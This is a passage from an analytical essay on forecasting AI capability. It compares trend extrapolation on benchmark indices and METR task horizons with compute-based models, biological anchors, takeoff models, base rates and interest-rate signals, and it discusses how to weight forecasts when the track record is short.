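| 9 June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 19 |

Nobody could have drawn exactly this line in September 2024, because it includes non-reasoning models released up to February 2025, but it shows that the new method caused two kinds of error. The frontier jumped almost at once, which threw off even a four-month forecast, and then rose more than twice as fast, which added to the error every month. By June 2026 the shortfall was almost as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The error is much larger than in Ho and colleagues' backtest, probably in part because the two trends start from different models.

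Epoch AI's current trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. That range allows for errors in the index, uncertainty about the slope and the usual scatter of models around the line, but not for another change of method. The equivalent range around the older line had an upper limit of about 139 in December 2024, and o1 scored well above that.

For a three-month forecast, the timing of releases can matter as much as the slope. The trend adds about 3.5 points in three months, and a single release can add nearly that much, as GPT-5.5 Pro did when it raised the frontier by 3.2 points in April 2026. On 13 August, Claude Fable 5 was still the best model in Epoch AI's data and was two points below the trend line, or about seven weeks of progress. This was well within the range, so it isn't evidence of a slowdown. But someone forecasting the next quarter then would have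 gained more from learning which models were about to come out than from a better estimate of the slope. Over two years, the gaps between releases largely even out.

### A backtest at several horizons

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closer to addressing how forecasts should change with distance. It compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Starting with four or five data points, Epoch AI fitted each curve, predicted the later data, then added another point and repeated this. It calculated the errors for the next release and for all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months.

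The main test, chosen in advance, was the six-month errors. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several other curves that bend upwards did almost as well, so the backtest can't identify the exact form of growth. On WeirdML, a single straight line was best. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

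The success of the two-line model depends partly on hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reason to draw a separate line for reasoning models, because nobody had released one. Epoch AI also took the ECI scores from its current archive, where later test results help to place earlier models on the scale. A stricter backtest would rebuild the index at each date, as Pimpale and colleagues did with PC-1. Apart from the division into reasoning and non-reasoning models, all eight curves use time as the only predictor, so the comparison doesn't show whether compute or any other variable becomes more useful at longer horizons.

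Detecting the next change early would help but is hard to do reliably. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, they could usually detect it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected a change 38% of the time on average. On the real data, their method estimated that the rate nearly doubled in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models appeared.

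For the software question, the evidence so far suggests that the best starting point at three months is the measured ability of current models, with an index to fill in missing scores and any available news about upcoming releases. At two years, a straight line that predicts the index from the date is still the best-tested option, but its published range is almost certainly too narrow. One way to widen the range is to include a slower line and a faster one as separate models and give each some weight, since the slope has already changed once in the past three years.

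### What breaks these predictors

Costa describes a benchmark result with the equation

score = h(θ; *p*, *r*, *j*) + error

where θ is the model's capability, *p* is the way testers prompt it and the tools they give it, *r* is the compute it may use while answering, and *j* is the method of judging answers. The function *h* depends on the benchmark and its version. A trend in scores is a trend in capability only if everything else in the equation stays the same, and over two years it seldom does.

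As a benchmark approaches saturation, the same gain in capability raises its score less. In Ho and colleagues' formula with a slope of 1, a one-unit gain raises a score from 38% to 62% in the middle of the range, but only from 95% to 98% near the top. Extrapolating raw scores would therefore make progress appear almost to stop. Zhu cites research by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. On new benchmarks, most models score close to zero, so the data give little indication of the capability level at which scores start to rise steeply. Ho and colleagues think their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

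Faulty questions lower the maximum score a model can reach. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model would score about 90%, and fitting a curve with a maximum of 100% would count the remaining gap as a lack of ability. Pimpale and colleagues assume that maximum for all six benchmarks in their backtest. In their data, Qwen2-72B also scored 38% on the hardest mathematics questions, while its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1%, lower than some much smaller models. A problem with the test or the scoring seems much more likely than a real loss of ability. Low scores like this one don't affect the frontier, but they affect the S-curve from capability to score, because that curve is fitted to every model.

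Developers may also train specifically for well-known tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results leading companies had published with benchmarks that none of them had reported. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, which is less than three months of progress at the average rate, and the difference could easily have been chance. An index therefore seems fairly robust to this problem, at least up to 2025, though a single popular benchmark might not be.

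Tools and inference budgets can change a score without any change in the model, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on SWE-bench Verified showed. Pimpale and colleagues fitted one trend to results from their simple scaffold and another that included the best public results, and the two trends reached 90% almost two years apart. In a two-year forecast, the choice of which results to include can matter as much as the choice of predictor. Reasoning models make it even harder to keep conditions constant, because the same model can score differently depending on how long it may think. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for this.

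A new version of a benchmark can also change the slope of a measured trend. Costa compared the task horizons of seven models on METR's original suite and its January 2026 suite. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If that ratio is right, the same models would have a doubling time about 17% shorter on the new suite, even if progress had not accelerated. Seven models are too few to measure the ratio well. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 models tested on both suites, assuming similar noise and spread of abilities.

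## Predictors for forecasts several years to decades ahead

Extrapolating a linear trend over time is the best-tested way to forecast AI capability two years ahead, but the spending behind that trend can't keep growing at its present rate for long. A ten-year forecast therefore benefits from a predictor that drives the trend. Training compute is the obvious candidate, but nobody knows how much of it developers will use in 2036 either.

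An input variable improves a long forecast only if the input is easier to predict than the target or the forecast is conditional on it. "If compute grows threefold a year, AI will reach this level by 2036" is a conditional forecast. A government deciding whether to limit compute could use this forecast without knowing how much compute companies would otherwise buy.

### Inputs against calendar time

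Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the choice between time and an input on the costs of 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

log cost = a − bt

Another was Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It replaces time with cumulative production, the number of units made so far:

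log cost = c − w × log(cumulative production)

Nagy and colleagues fitted each formula to the data up to a given year and forecast the later years. Wright's law was the most accurate, but Moore's law was only slightly worse, and the gap appeared mostly at long horizons. Forecast errors differed about a tenth as much between formulas as between technologies.

The two laws performed similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a constant *g* each year, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *b* = *wg*. Nagy and colleagues estimated *b*, *w* and *g* separately and found that this equation held closely.

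Adding variables made the forecasts worse. A formula with both time and cumulative production fitted past data well, but it forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A formula with annual and cumulative production did badly at long horizons, probably because of its extra parameter. Annual production alone was the weakest predictor at short horizons.

The comparison favoured Wright's law in one respect, since Wright's law forecasts the cost at a given level of production and somebody has to forecast production first. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out the error for a forecaster who knows future production exactly:

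variance of the error = s²(h + G²/Σ g_i²)

Here h is the forecast horizon in years, G is the total growth of log cumulative production over those years, each g_i is its growth in one past year, and s² is the variance of the yearly shocks that production doesn't explain. If production always grows at the same rate, G²/Σ g_i² equals h²/m, where m is the number of past yearly changes, and the formula becomes the one for a simple time trend. If growth has varied a lot, the slope term shrinks, because the forecaster has seen how costs respond to both fast and slow growth. In most of the production histories, growth was too steady for this to help much.

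Suppose that variations in compute growth cause half of the variance in the yearly shocks to software skill. A time trend fitted to six years of data then has a typical error ten years ahead of 5.2 times the size of a typical yearly shock. Knowing all future compute would reduce that to about 3.7. But a forecaster who extended the past trend in compute would still have an error of about 5.2, because the error in the compute forecast would carry over to software skill. Any improvement has to come from information about compute beyond its past trend, such as construction plans, contracts or physical limits.

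AI compute has grown about as smoothly as production did in many of these technologies, so compute and calendar time have been nearly interchangeable as predictors. Once compute growth changes, they will give different forecasts, and evidence from other technologies is mixed on which to trust. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of fields where patent output, a rough measure of research effort, did not grow exponentially but costs still fell exponentially, as if only time mattered. They also cite an older study in which production predicted costs far better than time did.

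Causation can also run the other way, because falling costs raise sales and therefore production. In AI, revenue from better models pays for more compute. A correlation between compute and capability may therefore overstate how much a cut in compute would slow progress.

### A task-horizon forecast based on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, developed a model for the case in which compute growth does change. Their first equation makes the task horizon *Y* depend on effective compute:

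Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. Their second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that a company spends on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. It can be steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which means

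growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

"Growth" here is the yearly change in the logarithm. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a company's research compute, so C and E grow at the same rate. This gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where γ is the percentage rise in the task horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. Between 2019 and 2025 both the task horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been constant as well. If it stays constant, growth in the task horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Halving compute growth would then double the doubling time, for example from 7 months to 14.

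To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. They inferred most of the models' task horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured Llama's directly, but less carefully than METR normally does. Across 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups.

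The line flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of text to model size, and therefore training efficiency, varied between models. After Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the single slope explained 94.9% of the variation. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms gives a task horizon about 2.8 times as long.

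Whitfill and colleagues don't regard this as decisive, since it rests on only two families. It also holds algorithms fixed, so it shows how capability responds to training compute but not whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. In their model, that second link accounts for nearly half of the growth in effective compute. Their method implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

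The projection uses OpenAI's forecast of its own spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that spending keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that. It also assumes that the computing power chips provide per dollar keeps rising at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. A one-month task horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

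The harder milestone slips further because more of the growth it needs falls after the slowdown. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later on the old trend would slip by one year, and a milestone due five years later would slip by five. The two paths hardly differ before 2028, so the compute plan adds almost nothing to a three-month forecast but changes a ten-year forecast substantially.

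If the slight flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve with diminishing returns to compute, the delay in reaching a one-week task horizon rose from two years to seven.

### What happens if AI speeds up research

The model's most important assumption is that compute is the only research input that matters. Under this assumption, AI systems that do the work of researchers would not speed up progress, because the shortage of compute for experiments would still limit it. The model therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware.

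In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. They use an estimate that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic research and compute for the rest. With λ/β at 0.95, the formula becomes

growth of Y ≈ γ × (1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of research labour)

They calculate that if compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, growth in the task horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Human staff growth has little effect on the result because it is slow, but AI labour could grow much faster. The table applies the formula to a few cases, with fourfold compute growth as the baseline.

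| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of research labour | Growth of the task horizon, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 100% |
| 2-fold | 1.6-fold | 57% |
| 2-fold | 6.7-fold | 100% |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 112% |

AI would cancel the slowdown if it made effective research labour grow almost sevenfold a year. But in this formula, labour can replace compute fairly easily. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, the last two rows are far too optimistic. METR's estimate that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is evidence against ignoring AI labour, but it covers only one company for about a year.

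Recent growth in the task horizon is also hard to reconcile with strict proportionality to compute. In OpenAI's data for 2018 to 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate. METR's later doubling time of 89 days implies 17-fold growth a year in the task horizon, so under strict proportionality compute should also have grown about 17-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of OpenAI's total computing power at about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Training models to carry out long sequences of actions may have produced a one-off gain, AI labour may already matter, or the true doubling time may be somewhat longer than 89 days. In any of these cases, compute alone would have been a poor predictor over the past two years, though it may still be a good one over the next decade.

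### Spending plans as a predictor

OpenAI has changed its plans several times since Whitfill and colleagues made their projection. In February 2026, it aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on compute through 2030 (Business Standard, *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO*, 2026). In July, the reported figure rose to $750 billion (Hess, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, 2026). A company presentation from the same month gave a total of about $856 billion, but this includes infrastructure and may not be comparable with the February target (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

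Such totals matter less for the forecast than they seem to, because the task horizon depends on how fast compute grows. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The table below shows what the two five-year totals would imply if spending rose at a steady rate from there. The third column includes the historical 30% annual improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness, and the last applies the proportional model with a starting doubling time of seven months.

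| Total for 2026–2030 | Growth of spending | Growth of compute | Doubling time of the task horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 45% a year | 1.9-fold a year | 15 months |
| $856 billion | 64% a year | 2.1-fold a year | 13 months |

Adding more than 40% to the budget shortens the doubling time by only about two months. With either total, the logarithmic growth rate of compute falls to roughly half its recent level. The steady growth after 2026 is an assumption. These totals also include compute used to serve customers, which Whitfill and colleagues left out.

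Training costs are closer to the input they used. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that in early 2026 OpenAI projected training costs of $32 billion in 2026, around $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, training costs double in 2027 and then rise by about 31% a year through 2030. The newer plan is larger, but it still includes a slowdown around 2028.

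Current spending shows little sign of that slowdown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications, puts November 2026 growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold a year for Anthropic. This is consistent with the plans, which also allow fast growth for another year or so.

Companies' computing plans for 2030 are a weak predictor. In early 2026 OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in cash that year and $57 billion in 2027. By December it expected $45 billion and $40 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). A company whose cash forecasts change this much within a year can't know its 2030 computing budget very precisely. Cash burn also depends on revenue, though, so these figures don't measure the error in the compute forecast.

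Signed contracts are harder to revise. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports an estimate by the broker Bernstein that OpenAI's disclosed agreements total $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. The estimate assumes that every project goes ahead on schedule, so delays or cancellations would lower it. New contracts would raise it. Revenue may help show whether companies can afford their plans, and some forecasters also use it to estimate when AI will automate coding.

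### Power, chips and money

Physical and financial limits are useful for long forecasts because they can show that a trend must slow, even when they don't show exactly when. The capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12, growth in power capacity will slow to 2.5-fold a year. Computing power will grow faster than electricity use because chips are also becoming more energy-efficient.

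Frontier AI companies have been able to grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply.

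The total supply of compute depends mainly on investment. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. Once the leading companies use most of the supply, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep compute growing fourfold a year, even allowing for better chips. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and exceed today's gross world product by about 2034. Only a large AI-driven increase in economic growth could support spending close to that level.

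These limits wouldn't stop progress, because companies could keep spending at a constant rate to add chips that improve with each generation. But a ten-year forecast that extends recent compute growth assumes either that AI will transform the economy soon or that something other than compute will become the main cause of progress.

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues examined power, chip production, data and the delays within very large clusters of chips. They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest limit. Edelman and Ho argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that growth should slow because larger projects take longer to build. Permits, power connections and chip orders come well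 before the compute does, so they could be fairly good predictors three to five years ahead, but they contain almost no information about the late 2030s.

### Biological anchors

Forecasts over decades need an estimate of how much compute the predicted AI would require, as well as how much will be available. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

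She bases her estimates of the requirement on biology. A human brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, though this figure is very uncertain. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so learning over a human lifetime corresponds to about 10^24 FLOP. At the other extreme, all the nervous systems in the history of evolution may have performed about 10^41 FLOP. A third estimate uses the amount of information in the human genome. The remaining three are based on how much training a neural network of about the brain's size would need, which depends on whether the feedback it learns from arrives after seconds or after much longer periods.

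Cotra combined these anchors in a way similar to model averaging. She gave 65% of the weight to the three neural-network anchors, 10% each to evolution and the genome, 5% to the human lifetime, and 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. She had to choose the weights by judgement because there was no transformative AI to test the anchors against. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052. In 2022 she revised her own median to around 2040.

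This forecast depends most on the compute requirement. Cotra assumed that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of American GDP. Under these assumptions, the effective compute of the largest run grows tenfold about every two and a half years, or about every four years once spending reaches its limit. If the requirement is a thousand times higher than expected, the forecast date is roughly 8 to 12 years later. The lifetime and evolution figures differ by 17 orders of magnitude.

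Uncertainty about the compute requirement matters less when growth is faster. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it grows tenfold in about ten months, and a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by two and a half years. The date then depends heavily on whether limits on power, chips and investment allow that growth to last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is a very poor guide to how much an AI needs, because the two use it so differently, and that the date depends on discoveries that compute trends can't predict. This is a strong objection to the individual anchors. GPT-4 used more than ten times the lifetime figure without transforming the economy, although Cotra had already adjusted that anchor upwards and given it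 little weight. The objection is weaker against a very wide range, because the anchors cover so many orders of magnitude that they exclude little.

### Models in which AI does the research

Cotra set the rate of algorithmic progress in advance. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, let that rate depend on AI itself. In his model, investment pays for chips and research, which raise effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute rises faster.

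Davidson's main inputs are the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks and the gap between that amount and the amount needed to automate 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His main result is the time from 20% to 100% automation. His best guess for the gap was a factor of about 10,000, and he gave about even odds that the transition would take less than three years. At the fifteenfold yearly growth used above, a gap of 10,000 takes 3.4 years to close, a gap of 10 takes ten months, and a gap of 100 million takes almost seven years. The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap, on which there is very little data.

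Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research. Suppose AI labour replaces experimental compute as the input in the equation for algorithms that Whitfill and colleagues use. With a fixed stock of chips, more efficient algorithms let a company run more AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless somebody adds more chips.

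Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which is too close to 1 to settle whether algorithms alone would accelerate progress. If compute also supplies a third of the research input and stays fixed, the relevant figure falls to 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64, and algorithms alone would not produce an acceleration. A forecaster looking a year ahead can ignore the ratio, but over ten years a small difference in its value, which is poorly measured, determines whether progress slows or explodes.

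*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model from Epoch AI, explains investment as well. It has one part for compute and algorithms, one that converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can automate, and one for the wider economy. Investors in the model put money into AI as long as the expected return justifies it, so spending responds to progress. The model produces paths for investment, automation and economic growth rather than a single date.

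This addresses a weakness in forecasts based on spending plans. OpenAI's plan for 2030 reflects what the company now expects AI to earn, and it would presumably spend more if AI began to replace large numbers of workers. But in the basic version of GATE, investors foresee the benefits of automation correctly, so they invest far more and far earlier than real companies have. The results again depend very strongly on the compute needed for full automation, and also on how easily automated tasks can substitute for those that only people can do.

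Adding these feedback effects makes a model more realistic in some ways, but each link adds a parameter. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-centric models and prediction markets now give central estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s. They also want independent researchers to test the models' main assumptions and compare their predictions with events. Until that happens, agreement between these models is weak evidence, because many of them share Cotra's framework and use similar estimates of the compute required.

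### Base rates

Davidson had earlier tried leaving out AI trends altogether. His *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) treats each year since AI research began in 1956 as an attempt to build AGI, then asks how likely the next attempt is to succeed after so many failures. If *f* is the probability that the first attempt would succeed and *n* attempts have failed, the probability for the next one is

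1/(1/f + n)

The chance of success within the next *k* years is

k/(k + n + 1/f − 1)

Laplace's rule of succession, a classic method for estimating the probability of events that have never happened, sets *f* at 1/2. Davidson considered this far too high, since it implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. He looked at base rates for other ambitious research goals and for technologies with very large effects, and chose a central value of about 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. By the end of 2026, 70 years had passed without success, so these values of *f* give the following probabilities.

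| First-year probability *f* | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 6% | 23% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 3% | 12% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

The value of *f* affects the forecast most, and it depends on which technologies are chosen as comparable. Davidson also counted attempts in units other than calendar years, such as a given percentage increase in the number of researcher-years or in compute. Both had grown quickly, so each year contained many more attempts, which raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from about 4% to 8%. His central estimate for 2100 was about 20%.

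The method uses nothing researchers have learned from the systems they have built, so 2026 counts as one more failure, just like 1966. That makes it a poor basis for a three-month forecast, where direct measurements are available, and a very incomplete one for a ten-year forecast. It is useful as a starting point because it doesn't depend on the compute requirement or the returns to research. A forecaster can give it some weight alongside the other models, particularly for dates so distant that present trends offer little guidance.

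### Long-term interest rates

Financial markets offer an indicator that already looks decades ahead. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. In a standard economic model,

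real interest rate = ρ + x + θg

where ρ is people's impatience, *x* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, no risk of extinction and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. Real rates in early 2023 were far too low for this, and the essay concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

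Comparing yields on bonds of different maturities could show roughly when investors expect growth to change. But low rates are weaker evidence against rapid growth than the simple formula suggests. If growth stays at 2% for ten years and then might rise to 10% for the following twenty, a 30-year bond would yield 3% if investors thought the rise impossible, 3.6% if they gave it a 20% chance, 4.7% if they gave it a 50% chance, and 8.3% if they were certain of it. The bond's price comes mostly from the future in which growth stays low, because its payout is worth more there. A 20% chance of transformation is a major risk for a policy maker, but it raises the yield by only 0.6 percentage points, an effect that changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy can easily hide.

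Investors may also be wrong or unable to act. Someone who bets on higher rates may wait years for a profit that will be of little use if AI brings extinction or abundance. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow reply that a trader can profit as soon as other investors change their minds, before AI has these effects. That is a fair answer if enough of them do so soon, but it doesn't show that today's prices contain better information than AI researchers have.

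In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi tested how US bond markets reacted to major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Either would be an odd response to better AI, and with only a few releases in two years, the falls could easily have had other causes. Rates could also rise in future because AI companies borrow heavily to build data centres, which would reflect expectations of profit more than a belief in transformative AI. For a ten-year forecast of software skill, interest rates deserve a small weight at most.

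## Setting weights when the history is short

Forecasters who combine several long-range predictors, such as compute plans, base rates and extended trends, have to decide how much weight to give each one. Horizon-specific averaging sets the weights by how well each predictor did in past forecasts made equally far ahead. Economists can do this because they have many decades of data, but AI forecasters have less than eight years. Nobody seems to have published horizon-specific Bayesian model averaging weights for AI progress, and in practice the long-range weights come from judgement.

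### Counting the windows

METR's record of task horizons starts with GPT-2, released in February 2019, 92 months before October 2026. To test a two-year forecast, a forecaster needs a two-year stretch of that record, called a *window*. The table shows how many windows the record contains.

| Forecast horizon | Separate windows | Windows if a new one starts every month | What the monthly windows are worth, in separate ones |
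|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 81 | 7.1 |
| 2 years | 3 | 69 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | 1 | 33 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting a new window every month adds many windows but little information, because neighbouring two-year windows share 23 of their 24 months. The last column gives the number of separate windows that would estimate the average change over one window as precisely as the overlapping windows do, assuming that monthly changes are independent. For two-year windows, 69 overlapping windows are about as precise as 3.3 separate ones.

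Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption of a new measurement every month, and METR measured only three models released before GPT-4. The pace of progress also seems to have changed in 2024, and a forecaster who discards the older data for that reason has about one two-year window left.

### Why overlap flatters slow predictors

Overlapping windows can also make a predictor look better at long range than it is. Many researchers have found that variables such as the dividend yield predict stock returns weakly over one year and much better over five. *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw, 2008) showed that the same pattern appears when the variable predicts nothing, provided that it changes slowly.

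Suppose a slow-moving predictor explains 5% of the variation in one-year changes purely by chance. Its value will be nearly the same next year, so the same accidental relationship applies to both halves of a two-year window, and the estimated effect doubles. The variation it seems to explain therefore quadruples, while the total variation in the target only doubles because independent yearly shocks partly cancel. As a result, the predictor seems to explain 10% of the variation at two years and, by the same reasoning, roughly 25% at five.

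Regressions over longer horizons add hardly any independent evidence. For a variable as persistent as the dividend yield, Boudoukh and colleagues calculated that the one-year estimate has a correlation of 99% with the two-year estimate and 94% with the five-year estimate.

Investment, staff numbers and compute growth all change slowly, which makes it hard to tell whether they really matter more for AI progress over long periods. If they do, their apparent predictive power should rise with the forecast horizon, but it should also rise if they don't matter and the result at the shortest horizon was luck. Testing each forecast on later data gives some protection, but the later windows overlap too.

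Overlapping outcomes also distort the weights. In the invented example with 20 quarters of data, the compute-only model got a weight of 0.72 for 24-month forecasts and the recent-scores model got 0.01. Those weights came from 13 overlapping outcomes, which carry about as much information as two separate ones. Scaling the models' scores down to match, with τ at about 1/6, changes the weights to 0.42 for the compute-only model, 0.22 for the recent-scores model and 0.36 for the model that uses both predictors. The data still slightly favor the compute-only model, but equal weights would be almost as reasonable.

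More data would help slowly. If the compute-only model kept the same average advantage over the recent-scores model, the odds in its favor would reach 20 to 1 after about ten separate two-year windows, or 20 years.

### Gaps in the record

Comparing predictors also requires measurements of the predictor and the target for the same systems. Costa's audit found both a compute estimate and a task horizon for only seven of 62 systems. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, have compute estimates, but none has a task horizon in the sample. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a task horizon, but most lack a compute estimate.

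A regression on those seven systems with an intercept, release date and compute would have just over two observations for each coefficient. Yao and colleagues needed five to estimate accuracy reliably.

The data also come mostly from one source. Costa collected 71 quantitative results, including benchmark scores, field experiments and efficiency measurements, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's task-horizon programme. Only six came from peer-reviewed publications. The sum of the squares of each source's share, a standard measure of concentration, is 0.542. Its reciprocal is 1.85, so the 16 sources provide about as much variety as two equal ones would. If METR's tasks suit the way companies now train their models, most of the results will share that bias, and measuring more models on the same tasks won't reveal it.

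Each doubling on METR's old test suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the January 2026 version, so joining the two without a correction would favour any forecasting model that had predicted an acceleration. That estimate ranged from 1.13 to 1.28 when Costa left out one AI model at a time. It treats the old measurements as exact, which usually makes such a slope too small, so the true figure may be larger.

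For older benchmarks, even the direction of the correction can depend on the scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 with scores in log odds and 1.31 with scores in percentages.

Costa acknowledges that the audit covers a selected sample of public records. AI companies have much fuller data on their own models and could fill in the missing compute figures, but they would still have only three separate two-year windows.

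A forecaster cannot score predictions of an event that has never happened, such as the automation of coding. They can check past forecasts of the ECI or revenue, but not a guess about the level either will have reached when coding is automated. Long-range weights therefore have to rest mostly on priors. If a forecaster starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of one model, and three windows of data favour the other by 2 to 1, the first model still gets two thirds of the weight.

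### Three anchors for an automated coder

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast that combines three methods using weights set by judgment. It predicts when there will be an *automated coder*, meaning AI that the leading AI company would dismiss its human software engineers to keep using for coding, if it had to choose. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead each chose their own inputs and weights. Their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a government slowdown would make the dates later.

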